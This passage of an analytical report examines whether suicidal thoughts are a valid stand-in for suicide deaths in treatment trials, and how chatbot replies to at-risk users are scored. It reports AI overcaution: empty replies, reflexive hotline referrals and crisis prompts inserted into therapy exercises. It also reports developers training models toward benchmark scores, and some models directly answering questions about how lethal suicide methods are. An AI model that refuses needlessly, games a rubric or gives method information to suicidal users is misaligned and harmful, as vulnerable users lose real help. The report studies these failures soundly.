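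Suicidal thoughts are also more useful for comparing groups than for predicting what will happen to one person. Among the veterans whom Louzon and colleagues studied, the suicide rate was 44 per 100,000 person-years for those who answered "not at all", and rose to 101, 147 and 176 with each more frequent answer. In an earlier study that SPRC's *PHQ-9 and Suicide Prevention* summarises, the 13% of patients with the most frequent thoughts accounted for 54% of suicides over the following year. If two groups of chatbot users are otherwise alike, the group with more suicidal thoughts will probably have more suicides.

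Suicidal thoughts can only help predict which group will have more deaths if the groups are alike. Hayward and colleagues point out that in a 2021 US survey, 1.6% of people aged 65 and over had seriously considered suicide in the past year, compared with about 6% of those aged 18 to 25. Yet the suicide rate was 40 per 100,000 among white men aged 75 and over, and 17.5 among men aged 18 to 25. A chatbot with mostly young users could therefore have far more users with suicidal thoughts than one with mostly old users, but far fewer deaths. Randomly assigning users to different versions of a chatbot would remove this problem, though a version could still change how closely suicidal thoughts and deaths are related.

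Suicidal thoughts and suicide deaths may also change differently over time in the same population. Yan, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide before and during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, pooled studies that compared the two periods. Outside clinical settings, suicidal ideation and suicide attempts each became about 14% more common during the pandemic. The suicide rate did not rise, and was an estimated 8% lower (rate ratio 0.92, confidence interval 0.84 to 1.01). The rise in ideation is less certain than it looks, because it appeared in surveys that questioned different people each time but not in studies that followed the same people. Still, anyone using those surveys to estimate deaths would have wrongly predicted an increase.

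## Whether treatments that reduce suicidal thoughts reduce suicides

The pandemic comparison covers whole populations, for whom many things changed at once. Treatments provide a better test of suicidal thoughts as a surrogate for suicide, because researchers can assign a treatment at random and see whether thoughts and deaths change together. *Is Suicide Ideation a Surrogate Endpoint for Geriatric Suicide?* (Links, Heisel and Quastel, 2005) looked for this kind of evidence in studies of older people. For suicidal thoughts to qualify as a surrogate, a treatment had to change them, and that change had to lead to fewer suicides. Of the 208 articles considered, only 19 had enough information to include. Six of those supported the surrogate, one counted against it, and 12 had too little information to tell.

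They concluded that the evidence for the surrogate was modest, partly because so few randomised trials had studied suicidal older people. Even "modest" may overstate the evidence, since we can't tell from a score of six to one how many fewer suicides to expect from a given fall in suicidal thoughts. Researchers still mostly measure suicidal thoughts without measuring deaths. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men*, a review of prevention programmes, included nine studies that measured suicidal thoughts but only one that reported on suicides, and nobody in that study died by suicide.

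### Antidepressants

The FDA has already used suicidal thoughts as a surrogate for suicide, though as a sign of harm rather than benefit. In 2004 it required antidepressants to carry a prominent warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. According to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*, the agency had combined the results of 24 trials, which included about 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those who took an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo. In another analysis, which used different statistical methods, the figures were 3% and 2%. Nobody in the trials died by suicide.

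The absence of deaths is only weak reassurance. Even at seven times the US suicide rate, we would expect fewer than one suicide among 4,400 patients followed for two months. The trials also typically excluded young people who were already suicidal. The FDA could act on the surrogate or wait for evidence about deaths that trials of this size could not provide.

People still disagree about whether the warning prevented deaths or caused them. Doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants to young people afterwards, and the youth suicide rate rose in 2004, so some researchers concluded that untreated depression had killed more people than the drugs would have. Critics replied that the FDA did not order the warning until October of that year, and that youth suicides fell in 2005, when prescribing dropped further. A later argument was about another surrogate, poisonings with psychiatric drugs. Some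 researchers found more of these among young people after the warnings and took this as a sign of more suicide attempts, but they found no increase in suicides, and critics thought such poisonings were a poor measure of attempts. All of this evidence comes from trends over time, which other events could have influenced.

The trials in adults were much larger in total. *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults* (2009) combines 372 placebo-controlled trials with 99,231 participants. Among people with psychiatric conditions, the effect of antidepressants on suicidality depended strongly on age. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 favours antidepressants.

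| Age | Suicidal thoughts or behaviour: odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Suicidal behaviour only: odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) | 2.30 (1.04 to 5.09) |
| 25 to 64 | 0.79 (0.64 to 0.98) | 0.87 (0.58 to 1.29) |
| 65 and over | 0.37 (0.18 to 0.76) | 0.06 (0.01 to 0.58) |

The two columns point in the same direction at every age. This gives only limited support for using suicidal thoughts as a guide to behaviour, because the first column includes everyone in the second, so the two were bound to agree to some extent. Among people under 25, the odds of suicidal behaviour rose by more than the odds of the combined measure. At ages 25 to 64, the combined measure improved significantly, but the result for behaviour was compatible with a benefit, no effect or a harm. The confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain these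 differences.

Antidepressants also show how an average can hide opposite effects. *Prevention of suicidal behavior with lithium treatment* (Tondo and Baldessarini, 2024) notes that analyses of these trials found no overall difference in suicidal risk when they did not separate patients by age.

None of this establishes whether antidepressants increase or reduce suicides. The "behaviour" column combines suicides with attempts and preparations, and Khan and colleagues' pooled data included only 42 suicides. *Methodological Flaws, Conflicts of Interest, and Scientific Fallacies* argues that the drugs may increase suicide risk in adults of any age, but the meta-analyses it cites have conflicting results. One found markedly more suicides and attempts among people taking antidepressants in long-term trials, while another found weak evidence of slightly more self-harm but no increase in suicides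 or suicidal thoughts. Tondo and Baldessarini consider the research too inconsistent to show either an increase or a decrease in people with mood disorders.

### A website for people with suicidal thoughts

The closest parallel to a chatbot is NowMattersNow.org, a free website with short videos in which people who have been suicidal describe how they cope using skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT). DBT is an intensive treatment that teaches people to manage strong emotions, and it has reduced repeat self-harm in several trials. Whiteside (2019), in *Development and Evaluation of a Web-Based Resource for Suicidal Thoughts*, analysed 3,670 responses to a survey shown to visitors while they were on the site. Visitors rated how intense their suicidal thoughts had been when they arrived and how intense they were at the time of the survey, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely overwhelming").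 The second rating was 0.21 points lower on average.

The change was small, about an eighth of a standard deviation, but the average visit lasted only a minute and a half. Of the 2,644 respondents who said they arrived with suicidal thoughts, 29% reported improvement, 63% no change and 8% worsening. Whiteside concluded that clinicians could refer suicidal people to the site with some confidence for short-term help.

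However, the survey had no control group. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, so some would have felt better a few minutes later anyway, and Whiteside acknowledges that distraction alone might have had an effect. Respondents also gave both ratings at the same time, so people who liked the site may have remembered feeling worse on arrival than they did. Fewer than 3% of the site's 138,386 visitors responded. The average improvement was about the same whether the survey appeared after one, three or eight minutes. If the videos were responsible, people who had longer to watch them should probably have improved more. This comparison is imperfect, though, because phone users all received the survey after one minute and were more distressed to begin with.

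Randomised trials of other online programmes have had weaker results. *Effectiveness of online and mobile telephone applications (‘apps’)* reports that the odds of having suicidal thoughts fell by almost two-thirds in three before-and-after studies, but the one randomised trial showed no clear effect by its final follow-up. *A Systematic Review of the Evidence Supporting Mobile‐ and Internet‐Based Psychological Interventions* pools 13 randomised comparisons. On average, suicidal thoughts fell by 0.12 standard deviations more with the programmes than without them, but the confidence interval included zero.

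### More self-harm in a large trial

Gregory Simon, who had led the study of questionnaire answers and later suicides among 510,000 outpatients, tested online training in the same DBT skills in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). His team searched the records of four US health systems for outpatients who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of recent days, and randomly assigned 18,882 of them to three groups. Staff invited one group to use the online training and offered a second group care management, which meant regular risk assessments and help with staying in treatment. They did not contact the third group, which continued with usual care.

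*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of two programmes, care management and skills training. The researchers designed it to detect a 25% reduction in suicide attempts, the smallest benefit that would have persuaded the health systems to adopt such a programme. Instead, 206 people in the skills training group harmed themselves, fatally or not, within 18 months, compared with 162 in the usual care group. The hazard ratio was 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64), with a 97.5% confidence interval because the researchers were testing two programmes. The care management group had 172 cases, and its hazard ratio of 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) was not significantly different from 1.

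The website and the trial used much of the same material. *Brief Interventions via Electronic Health Record Messaging for Population-Based Suicide Prevention* (Whiteside, Richards and Simon, 2021) describes a pilot of the training used in the trial. The videos that make up most of the training are also on NowMattersNow.org, and both versions teach the same four skills: mindfulness, mindfulness of current emotion, paced breathing and "opposite action" (acting against the urges that come with a painful emotion). The trial's version added exercises, worksheets and a coach who sent encouragement and reminders for up to a year. There was a larger difference between the people who used the two versions. About half of the visits to the website began with an ordinary search, whereas patients in the trial received an unsolicited invitation after a medical appointment, and further invitations if they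 did not respond.

People reported slightly weaker suicidal thoughts after seeing the website, but patients invited to use similar material harmed themselves more often than those in usual care. These results resemble the surrogate paradox but do not demonstrate it, because the researchers never contacted the usual-care group and so could not compare suicidal thoughts between the trial's groups. The training may have increased suicidal thoughts as well as self-harm. If so, a randomised comparison of suicidal thoughts would have pointed to the harm, and the mistake would be trusting a survey without a control group.

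Chance may account for some of the increase. With 368 cases in the two groups, the hazard ratio had to reach about 1.27 to be statistically significant by the trial's standard. The result was barely above that threshold, so it probably overstates any harm. Full DBT reduces self-harm, which also makes a large harmful effect from a brief version less likely.

Recording bias could also explain the increase. People with a coach might have been more willing to seek care after harming themselves, or to tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate. *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) reports two preplanned checks for this. The first counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, since badly injured people are likely to receive care whether or not they have a coach. The hazard ratio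 was 1.34, so differences in seeking care probably don't explain the result. The second added injuries and poisonings that medical records had not confirmed as self-harm. The ratio fell to 1.17, which suggests that greater willingness to admit intent could explain part of the increase. But some of the added injuries were presumably accidents, which would pull the ratio towards 1 anyway. Neither ratio was statistically significant.

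Only 39% of patients ever engaged with the training, and 12% continued beyond three months. Low engagement could explain a lack of benefit, but not harm. If the training affected only the people who engaged, and they would otherwise have had the same risk as everyone else, it must have raised their risk by about 75% to produce the 29% increase across the whole group. That would be a surprisingly large effect for short videos and messages. The invitations and reminders might also have upset people who never opened the programme. Simon thinks staff need feedback from patients so that they can stop contacting those who find the messages unhelpful.

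NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that self-harm was most common among patients who started a programme and gave up within three months, and least common among those who actively declined one. People in worse distress may be more likely both to try a programme and to abandon it, so this does not show that giving up caused self-harm. The pattern did distort the trial's safety monitoring, because an ethics board had ruled that interim analyses could not include patients who declined a programme. Leaving out these lowest-risk patients made the programmes look more dangerous than they were. In 2019 one interim analysis suggested that a programme was causing harm, but the signal fell below the warning threshold once the statisticians added those patients back.

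Gratzer's *From the Editor* quotes an editorial by Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon, who thought the trial probably had too little power because most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves. This is a fair criticism of its ability to detect a benefit, since so few people in usual care harmed themselves that the trial had only slightly more than an even chance of detecting a 25% reduction. But low power does not explain an increase in self-harm, except by making an exaggerated result more likely. Most plausibly, the training did not help and may have done some harm. Psychiatric News (2022) quotes the researchers' conclusion that these low-intensity versions had "no benefit over usual care in these health systems".

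This trial was too small to show whether the training changed the number of suicides. The three groups had a total of 45 deaths from self-harm, even though patients died this way at more than ten times the US suicide rate. A comparison of any two groups would therefore include about 30 deaths. By the earlier formula, a comparison with 30 deaths has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if a programme nearly triples suicides or cuts them by almost two-thirds. If the training increased suicides by 29%, the same increase as for self-harm overall, the trial had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting it.

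### Fewer attempts without fewer suicidal thoughts

Using suicidal thoughts as a surrogate can also lead evaluators to miss a treatment's benefit. The Attempted Suicide Short Intervention Program (ASSIP) is a brief therapy for people who have recently attempted suicide. *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations* reports that people who received it had an 83% lower risk of another attempt over two years than a control group (hazard ratio 0.17, confidence interval 0.07 to 0.46). Yet *A Novel Brief Therapy for Patients Who Attempt Suicide*, the report of the trial, found that suicidal thoughts became less severe over time in both groups, with no difference between them. The trial was small and probably overstates the effect on attempts, but an evaluator who looked only at suicidal thoughts would have seen no benefit.

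Some researchers use changes in suicidal thoughts to decide which treatments deserve a larger trial. *A Brief Mobile-Augmented Suicide Prevention Intervention for People With Psychotic Disorders* describes a planned pilot trial that would lead to further work only if suicidal thoughts improved. This is a sensible way to ration expensive trials if treatments work by reducing suicidal thoughts. But it would have excluded ASSIP, which may instead have helped people get through a crisis without acting on their thoughts.

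The review of brief therapies also includes a trial in which suicides fell by 90% over 18 months (relative risk 0.10, confidence interval 0.02 to 0.45). This is rare evidence of an effect on deaths, but the review reports no result for suicidal thoughts from that trial, so the trial cannot help show whether suicidal thoughts are a valid surrogate for suicide.

### Lithium

Lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder and severe depression, has been a leading candidate for preventing suicide. In 29 open studies, in which patients and doctors knew who was taking it, Tondo and Baldessarini found that suicides and attempts were about four times as common without lithium as with it. These comparisons could easily mislead, partly because lithium requires regular blood tests, which keep people who stay on it in contact with doctors. Tondo and Baldessarini also found in an earlier study that suicidal acts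 became 20 times as common in the months after patients stopped lithium, before falling back to their original rate. Comparing people on lithium with people who have just stopped therefore exaggerates how many suicidal acts the drug prevents.

The benefit looks smaller in randomised trials. In six trials that compared lithium with a placebo, suicides and attempts were 1.9 times as common on placebo (confidence interval 0.89 to 4.08). Tondo and Baldessarini later combined 13 trials that compared lithium with a placebo or another drug. Of 1,498 people on lithium, 14 attempted suicide or died by suicide, compared with 36 of the 2,338 others (odds ratio 0.49, confidence interval 0.28 to 0.86). The result is promising, but it depends on only 50 cases, and the trials mostly recorded suicidal acts as side effects rather than as a planned outcome.

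Katz and colleagues had less encouraging results when they gave lithium or a placebo, in addition to usual treatment, to 519 US veterans with depression or bipolar disorder who had recently survived a suicide attempt or a similar crisis. They stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show a benefit. By then, 65 veterans on lithium and 62 on placebo had had another suicide-related event. Critics objected that many of the veterans had too little lithium in their blood or stopped taking it, which would weaken any real effect. Tondo and Baldessarini count only four suicidal acts from this trial, one on lithium and three on placebo, so it counts in lithium's favour in their meta-analysis even though the full set of events shows no benefit.

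Even if lithium prevents suicides, it may not do so mainly by reducing suicidal thoughts. Tondo and Baldessarini suggest that it prevents relapses of depression and may make people less impulsive and agitated. They also found about twice as many attempts per suicide among people taking lithium, which suggests that attempts were less often fatal. If so, deaths would fall by more than attempts, and a trial that counted attempts would underestimate the benefit. In one short trial, adding lithium to an antidepressant reduced scores for suicidal thoughts more than adding a placebo, but nobody in either group attempted suicide, so the trial could not show whether reducing suicidal thoughts prevents suicides.

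### Ketamine

There is good reason to think that ketamine, an anaesthetic that some doctors use for severe depression, relieves suicidal thoughts, but there is almost no evidence on how it affects deaths. *Ketamine treatment alleviates suicide ideation in high-risk populations* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combined 21 studies with 927 participants in total. Suicidal thoughts fell by 1.4 standard deviations, more than ten times the average effect of the online programmes. The true effect may be smaller, because eight of the studies were open-label, meaning the participants knew what they were taking, and Tang and colleagues rate the evidence as low quality.

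The relief comes quickly, but researchers do not know how long it lasts. Only six studies followed people after treatment, and the improvement was statistically significant at two weeks but not at one month or six months. The benefit may have lasted longer than two weeks, because the estimated effect was as large at one month as at the start, but its confidence interval ran from a reduction of three standard deviations to a slight increase. If the effect lasts only two weeks, it could save lives when the danger is that brief, but it would do little for people who remain at risk for years.

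Tang and colleagues did not examine attempts or deaths, and Tondo and Baldessarini describe ketamine's effects on suicidal behaviour as unknown. The studies were far too small to show an effect on suicides. Research on psilocybin, the psychedelic in certain mushrooms, has the same gap. *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths* found that suicidal thoughts fell by 0.24 standard deviations more with psilocybin than in control groups across seven randomised trials. None of the studies it reviewed reported suicides.

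### Is there a trial-level association?

Nobody has shown that a treatment's effect on suicidal thoughts predicts its effect on suicides. The main obstacle is again the number of deaths such a test requires. Ten trials that could each detect a 20% reduction in suicides would together need to record about 6,300 deaths. Even if all the participants had recently harmed themselves, that would take around 700,000 person-years of follow-up.

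Attempts are much more common than suicides, so it would be easier to test whether effects on suicidal thoughts predict effects on attempts. The existing results are mixed. Antidepressants seem to increase both suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people, which supports using thoughts as a surrogate, but ASSIP reduced attempts without a detectable effect on thoughts. Even a strong association with attempts would leave the effect on deaths uncertain, because a treatment can also change how often attempts are fatal, as lithium may do.

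The lack of a demonstrated association is not evidence that none exists. A treatment that lastingly relieved severe suicidal thoughts and did nothing else would probably prevent some suicides. But chatbots do many other things, and no trial provides a reliable way to convert a fall in their users' suicidal thoughts into a number of lives saved.

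## Scoring what chatbots say to people at risk

Most published evidence on chatbots consists of scores for their replies, usually to simulated users. This is less direct evidence about deaths than trials of suicide treatments provide, since those trials at least record how participants say they feel. Scoring replies is quick and cheap, and it can reveal a dangerous reply before a real user receives it. But each score depends on many choices by the evaluator, and nobody has shown that people who use higher-scoring chatbots are less likely to die by suicide.

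### How a reply becomes a score

The evaluator first needs messages for the chatbot to answer. The simplest test uses single questions. A scripted conversation uses several user messages written in advance, so every chatbot receives the same messages, even when they don't fit its last reply. In a simulated conversation, a second language model plays the user and responds to whatever the chatbot writes.

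The evaluator then has to define a good reply. Some tests record only whether the chatbot answered the question. Others use a rubric, a list of things a reply should do, such as asking directly about suicidal thoughts, and things it should not do. The evaluator has clinicians or another language model (a "model judge") apply the rubric, then combines their grades.

Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's side of 718 conversations. A language model drafted most of the criteria for a good reply, and clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafts and added many of their own. They also gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. Three model judges decide by majority whether a reply meets each criterion, and

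score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

A reply that meets criteria with weights of 20 and 10 but misses one with a weight of 15 scores 30/45, or 67%. A model's overall score is its average across all the conversations. With this method, a reply can make up for a serious omission by doing several other things well.

VERA-MH (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) is a test from the mental health company Spring Health. A language model plays 100 invented users, 90 of whom have some risk of suicide. A model judge then works through up to 35 questions about each conversation, starting with the most serious failures. It rates the conversation in five areas, such as detecting risk and guiding the user to human care, and the first failure it finds in an area determines the rating for that area. The test reports the share of conversations rated "best practice",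 "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm" in each area, with no overall score.

### Direct answers and refusals

One of the best-known tests is *Evaluation of alignment between large language models and expert clinicians in suicide risk assessment*, a 2025 study by Ryan McBain and colleagues. Thirteen clinicians rated how dangerous it would be to directly answer each of 30 questions about suicide. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The clinicians did not rate the 9,000 replies, so the test measures only whether chatbots avoid direct answers when experts think those answers would be dangerous.

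According to *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered the questions with the highest risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered those with the lowest. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the three levels in the middle (low, medium and high risk). Claude's odds of answering directly were twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's.

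A direct answer is sometimes the right one. Cantor and colleagues used the same 30 questions, one of which comes from a person with suicidal thoughts who wants advice. Grok answered it directly in all 100 attempts through the developer interface, but in none of 100 through the consumer app. An evaluator who counted every non-answer as safe would give the app a perfect score on this question for declining to advise a suicidal person.

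For questions in the second-highest risk category, the five consumer apps gave direct answers 48.4% of the time and the developer interfaces 80.1%. Companies can add instructions and filters to their apps that the underlying model lacks. But Gemini answered directly slightly more often in its app than through its developer interface. Most of the larger tests, including VERA-MH and DistressBench, use developer interfaces, so their scores may not apply to the consumer apps. A good result for an app is also weak evidence about the games and companion products that other companies build on the same model.

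### Scores for recent models

OpenAI tested ChatGPT on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an October 2025 update raised the share of replies that met the company's standards from 77% to 91%, which cut failures by about three-fifths. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so failures should be much rarer than 9% in ordinary use. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company builds such tests around cases that its existing models handle badly. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it favours the newer model, because the test concentrates on the old model's weaknesses and may miss new ones.

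In October 2026, Rein and colleagues published broader results for 25 models. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%, and the median was 71.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6%, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 68.9%. The clinicians' replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria while writing. The table shows the share of weighted criteria that the models met in each area.

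| Area | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Offering practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models did well at avoiding bad behaviour and worse at giving active help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one practical step that clinicians wanted. In a sample of 200 conversations with a missed step, 94.5% still included a suggestion of human help, such as a crisis line or a relative, but the model often left out the specific service or safety step on the clinicians' list. If the sample is representative, the models suggested no human help in only about 2% of the conversations where they fully recognised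 the crisis. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in *Time*, therefore overstates the problem by saying that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources.

The ranking also depends partly on length. Muse Spark 1.2's replies were typically 747 words long, more than twice the median for all the models, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. After an adjustment for length, the model fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may penalize long replies too much, because a safety plan takes space, but someone in a crisis may not read a reply that long.

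Whether a newer model scores higher than an older one can depend on how the test scores empty replies. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 7.5% of attempts overall, 34.2% of attempts at conversations with an escalating user, and 0.8% of attempts at conversations about planning suicide. Rein and colleagues scored empty replies as zero, but a test that rewarded refusal would have counted them as passes. Fable 5.1 returned empty replies less often and scored 2 points higher overall, but in the conversations that both versions answered, it scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%.

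An overall score can also improve without any progress on suicide. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When they told the chatbots the user's age and instructed them to focus on safety, the overall failure rate fell from 43.3% to 24.9%, and the rate for emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and to self-harm about 75% of the time.

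### What connects a score to a death

A higher score will mean fewer deaths only if people at risk write messages like those in the test, the product replies as it did in the test, and those replies change what people do. Cantor and colleagues' results cast doubt on the second condition, and the first is also doubtful. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians gave VERA-MH's simulated users an average of 2.9 out of 5 for how realistically they communicated. The evaluators had instructed some simulated users to be open about their suicidal thoughts and others to be guarded, but the clinicians' ratings of openness matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time. If the guarded users are too open, a chatbot will seem better at detecting hidden risk than it is.

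To check the third condition, researchers would need to estimate the trial-level association between scores and deaths across several versions of a chatbot, and nobody has the data. Rein and colleagues state that they do not claim their scores correlate with real-world harm.

Without data on deaths, the case for a score depends on expert judgement, and experts often disagree. The clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. If half the replies were acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, OpenAI's figures would then be about 0.4 to 0.5, assuming they were not already corrected for chance.

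Agreement on VERA-MH was better. Bentley and colleagues had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations, and the clinicians' chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. All three gave the same rating 75% of the time. But when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". All six clinicians in the study worked for Spring Health and had trained on its rubric, so a wider group would probably agree less.

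A model judge agreed with the majority of the clinicians at 0.81, which supports using models to grade large numbers of conversations. However, the four models tested as judges missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that most clinicians rated as having "high potential for harm". Models may also rate replies too favorably without a detailed rubric. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) had three older models rate possible replies to suicidal people. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* reports that all three rated the replies as more appropriate than expert suicidologists did. Claude's overall accuracy was higher than that of trained mental health professionals, while Gemini's was about the same as that of untrained school staff.

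A rubric that clinicians apply consistently may still fail to identify good replies. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed fairly well on whether a reply met each criterion (0.64 after correction for chance) but hardly agreed on whether they would send it to the user (about 0.05). Replies that a clinician would have sent met 66.5% of the criteria on average, and the others met 58.2%. A gain of a few points on such a test is weak evidence of better care, let alone of fewer deaths.

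### Whether a referral leads to help

Most rubrics reward a chatbot for directing suicidal users to a crisis line or other human help, and almost every chatbot now does so. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts to one of 17 chatbots (*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, 2026). The chatbot's first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them. A test that scored only the first reply would therefore show almost no difference between the chatbots.

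The user then turned down the suggestion up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. In all five product lines with two tested versions, the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. The chatbots that stopped sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support.

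Repeating a referral is not clearly better than not repeating it, however. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral, but after the user changed the subject it asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies. Which of them scores higher therefore depends on whether a test measures repeated referrals or questions about safety. Suicide prevention courses teach people to find out why someone does not want help, but very few chatbots did this. Of 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help, only 2% asked what was stopping them.

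Real people often ignore referrals. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which only a minority of people who saw crisis line details while searching online about suicide called the line. Many patients also miss their follow-up appointments after an emergency visit for a suicidal crisis. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes towards seeking it but have not, on average, led more people to do so. People with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help, so the users who most need a referral may be the least likely to act on it.

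Finding out whether referrals prevent suicides is even harder. Suppose that one in ten people who see a crisis line number call it, and that calling halves their risk. Suicides among everyone who sees the number would then fall by 5%, and by the earlier formula a study would have to record about 11,900 deaths to detect this. None of these tests followed anyone after a referral. In the large trial of outreach to outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts, offering care management had no detectable effect on self-harm, even though it is a far more intensive offer than a phone number. An evaluator should not count each referral as a death prevented, or even as a call, although the trial does not show that crisis lines fail the people who call them.

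A referral that many rubrics would reward in one conversation can be a mistake in another. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) tested models in simulated therapy, including a treatment for trauma in which patients deliberately relive a distressing memory to learn that they can bear it. In 274 cases, a model brought up crisis hotlines or emergency services during an exercise where they did not belong. Gemini accounted for 139 of these cases and Claude Sonnet for two.

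### Training towards the score

Developers also use these tests to improve their products. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies and used them both to train ChatGPT and to track its performance. The rise from 77% to 91% therefore shows that the model learned to follow the guides. Whether it became more helpful depends on whether the guides are right, and a test based on the same guides cannot reveal their mistakes. The clinicians who compared the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o provide a somewhat more independent check. They found 52% fewer undesired answers about suicide and self-harm from the new model. Rein and colleagues keep half of their conversations private and ask developers not to train on the rest, because a model that had learned their rubrics would score well even if it had not improved in other ways.

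A developer can raise a chatbot's score without helping users. Longer replies meet more criteria, and giving a crisis line number at the first mention of sadness ensures that no referral is missing. Users may respond to such changes by leaving. Belli and colleagues told their simulated users to end a conversation if they expected to get nothing more from it, and many seemed to quit in frustration. These simulated users were language models following instructions, so their behavior only hints at what people would do. Most rubrics would not record whether a real user left.

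Users might also stop mentioning suicide. Suppose that 1,000 people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts and 77% of them, or 770 people, get a good reply. The developer then retrains the chatbot so that 91% of replies are good, but the new style puts some people off and only 800 mention their thoughts. The number who get a good reply falls to 728, although the score has risen by 14 points. Fewer people get a good reply than before if more than about 15% stop disclosing. There is no evidence that ChatGPT's update had this effect, but a test with a fixed set of conversations could not detect it, because the simulated user always discloses.

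Some models seem to engage less when users are in trouble. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) had 43 practising and trainee therapists assess OLMo-2-32b, a model whose training data and code are public. As users gave more signs of suicide risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, the opposite of what clinicians recommend. The study doesn't show whether safety training caused this, and other models may behave differently.

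### Liability and minimum standards

Critics of recent lawsuits and laws think these will push developers towards this kind of caution. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that companies at risk of being sued will give crisis line numbers to people who never mentioned suicide, or end conversations. A family can point to a harmful reply in a chat log, but if someone receives a phone number, closes the app and dies, the log makes the company look careful. The company therefore has a reason to prefer the cautious reply even if it leads to more deaths. Miers and Yeh suggest shielding developers from some liability so that they can invest in better support without fearing blame for every death.

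Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, also attribute stock referrals to concerns about liability. Several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot. They worry that a teenager who describes their distress for the first time and gets a standard helpline message may not try again. They object to referral as a substitute for conversation, and want chatbots to keep talking while helping the user find support. In a survey they cite, most American adults who had used a chatbot in a mental health crisis wanted as much help as possible, including referrals.

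The evidence that liability has made chatbots withdraw is mixed. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. Nepal and colleagues found that chatbots' first replies were nearly identical, which is consistent with legal pressure. However, 14 of the 17 chatbots they tested offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of replies after a refusal, so most were not cutting people off. The study used developer interfaces, and companies may be more cautious in their own apps, as Grok's refusals suggest.

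Supporters of minimum standards can reply that some failures are clear enough to prohibit. Elbarbary and colleagues describe an evaluation in which none of 29 commercial mental health chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis, and they want companies to prove their products are clinically safe before release. In the 2025 study by McBain and colleagues, ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about the lethality of suicide methods. Clinicians in the study by Bentley and colleagues also found that a few chatbot replies shared information about possible methods. A rule against such replies deprives suicidal users of little, and regulators can check compliance without knowing how many deaths the rule prevents.

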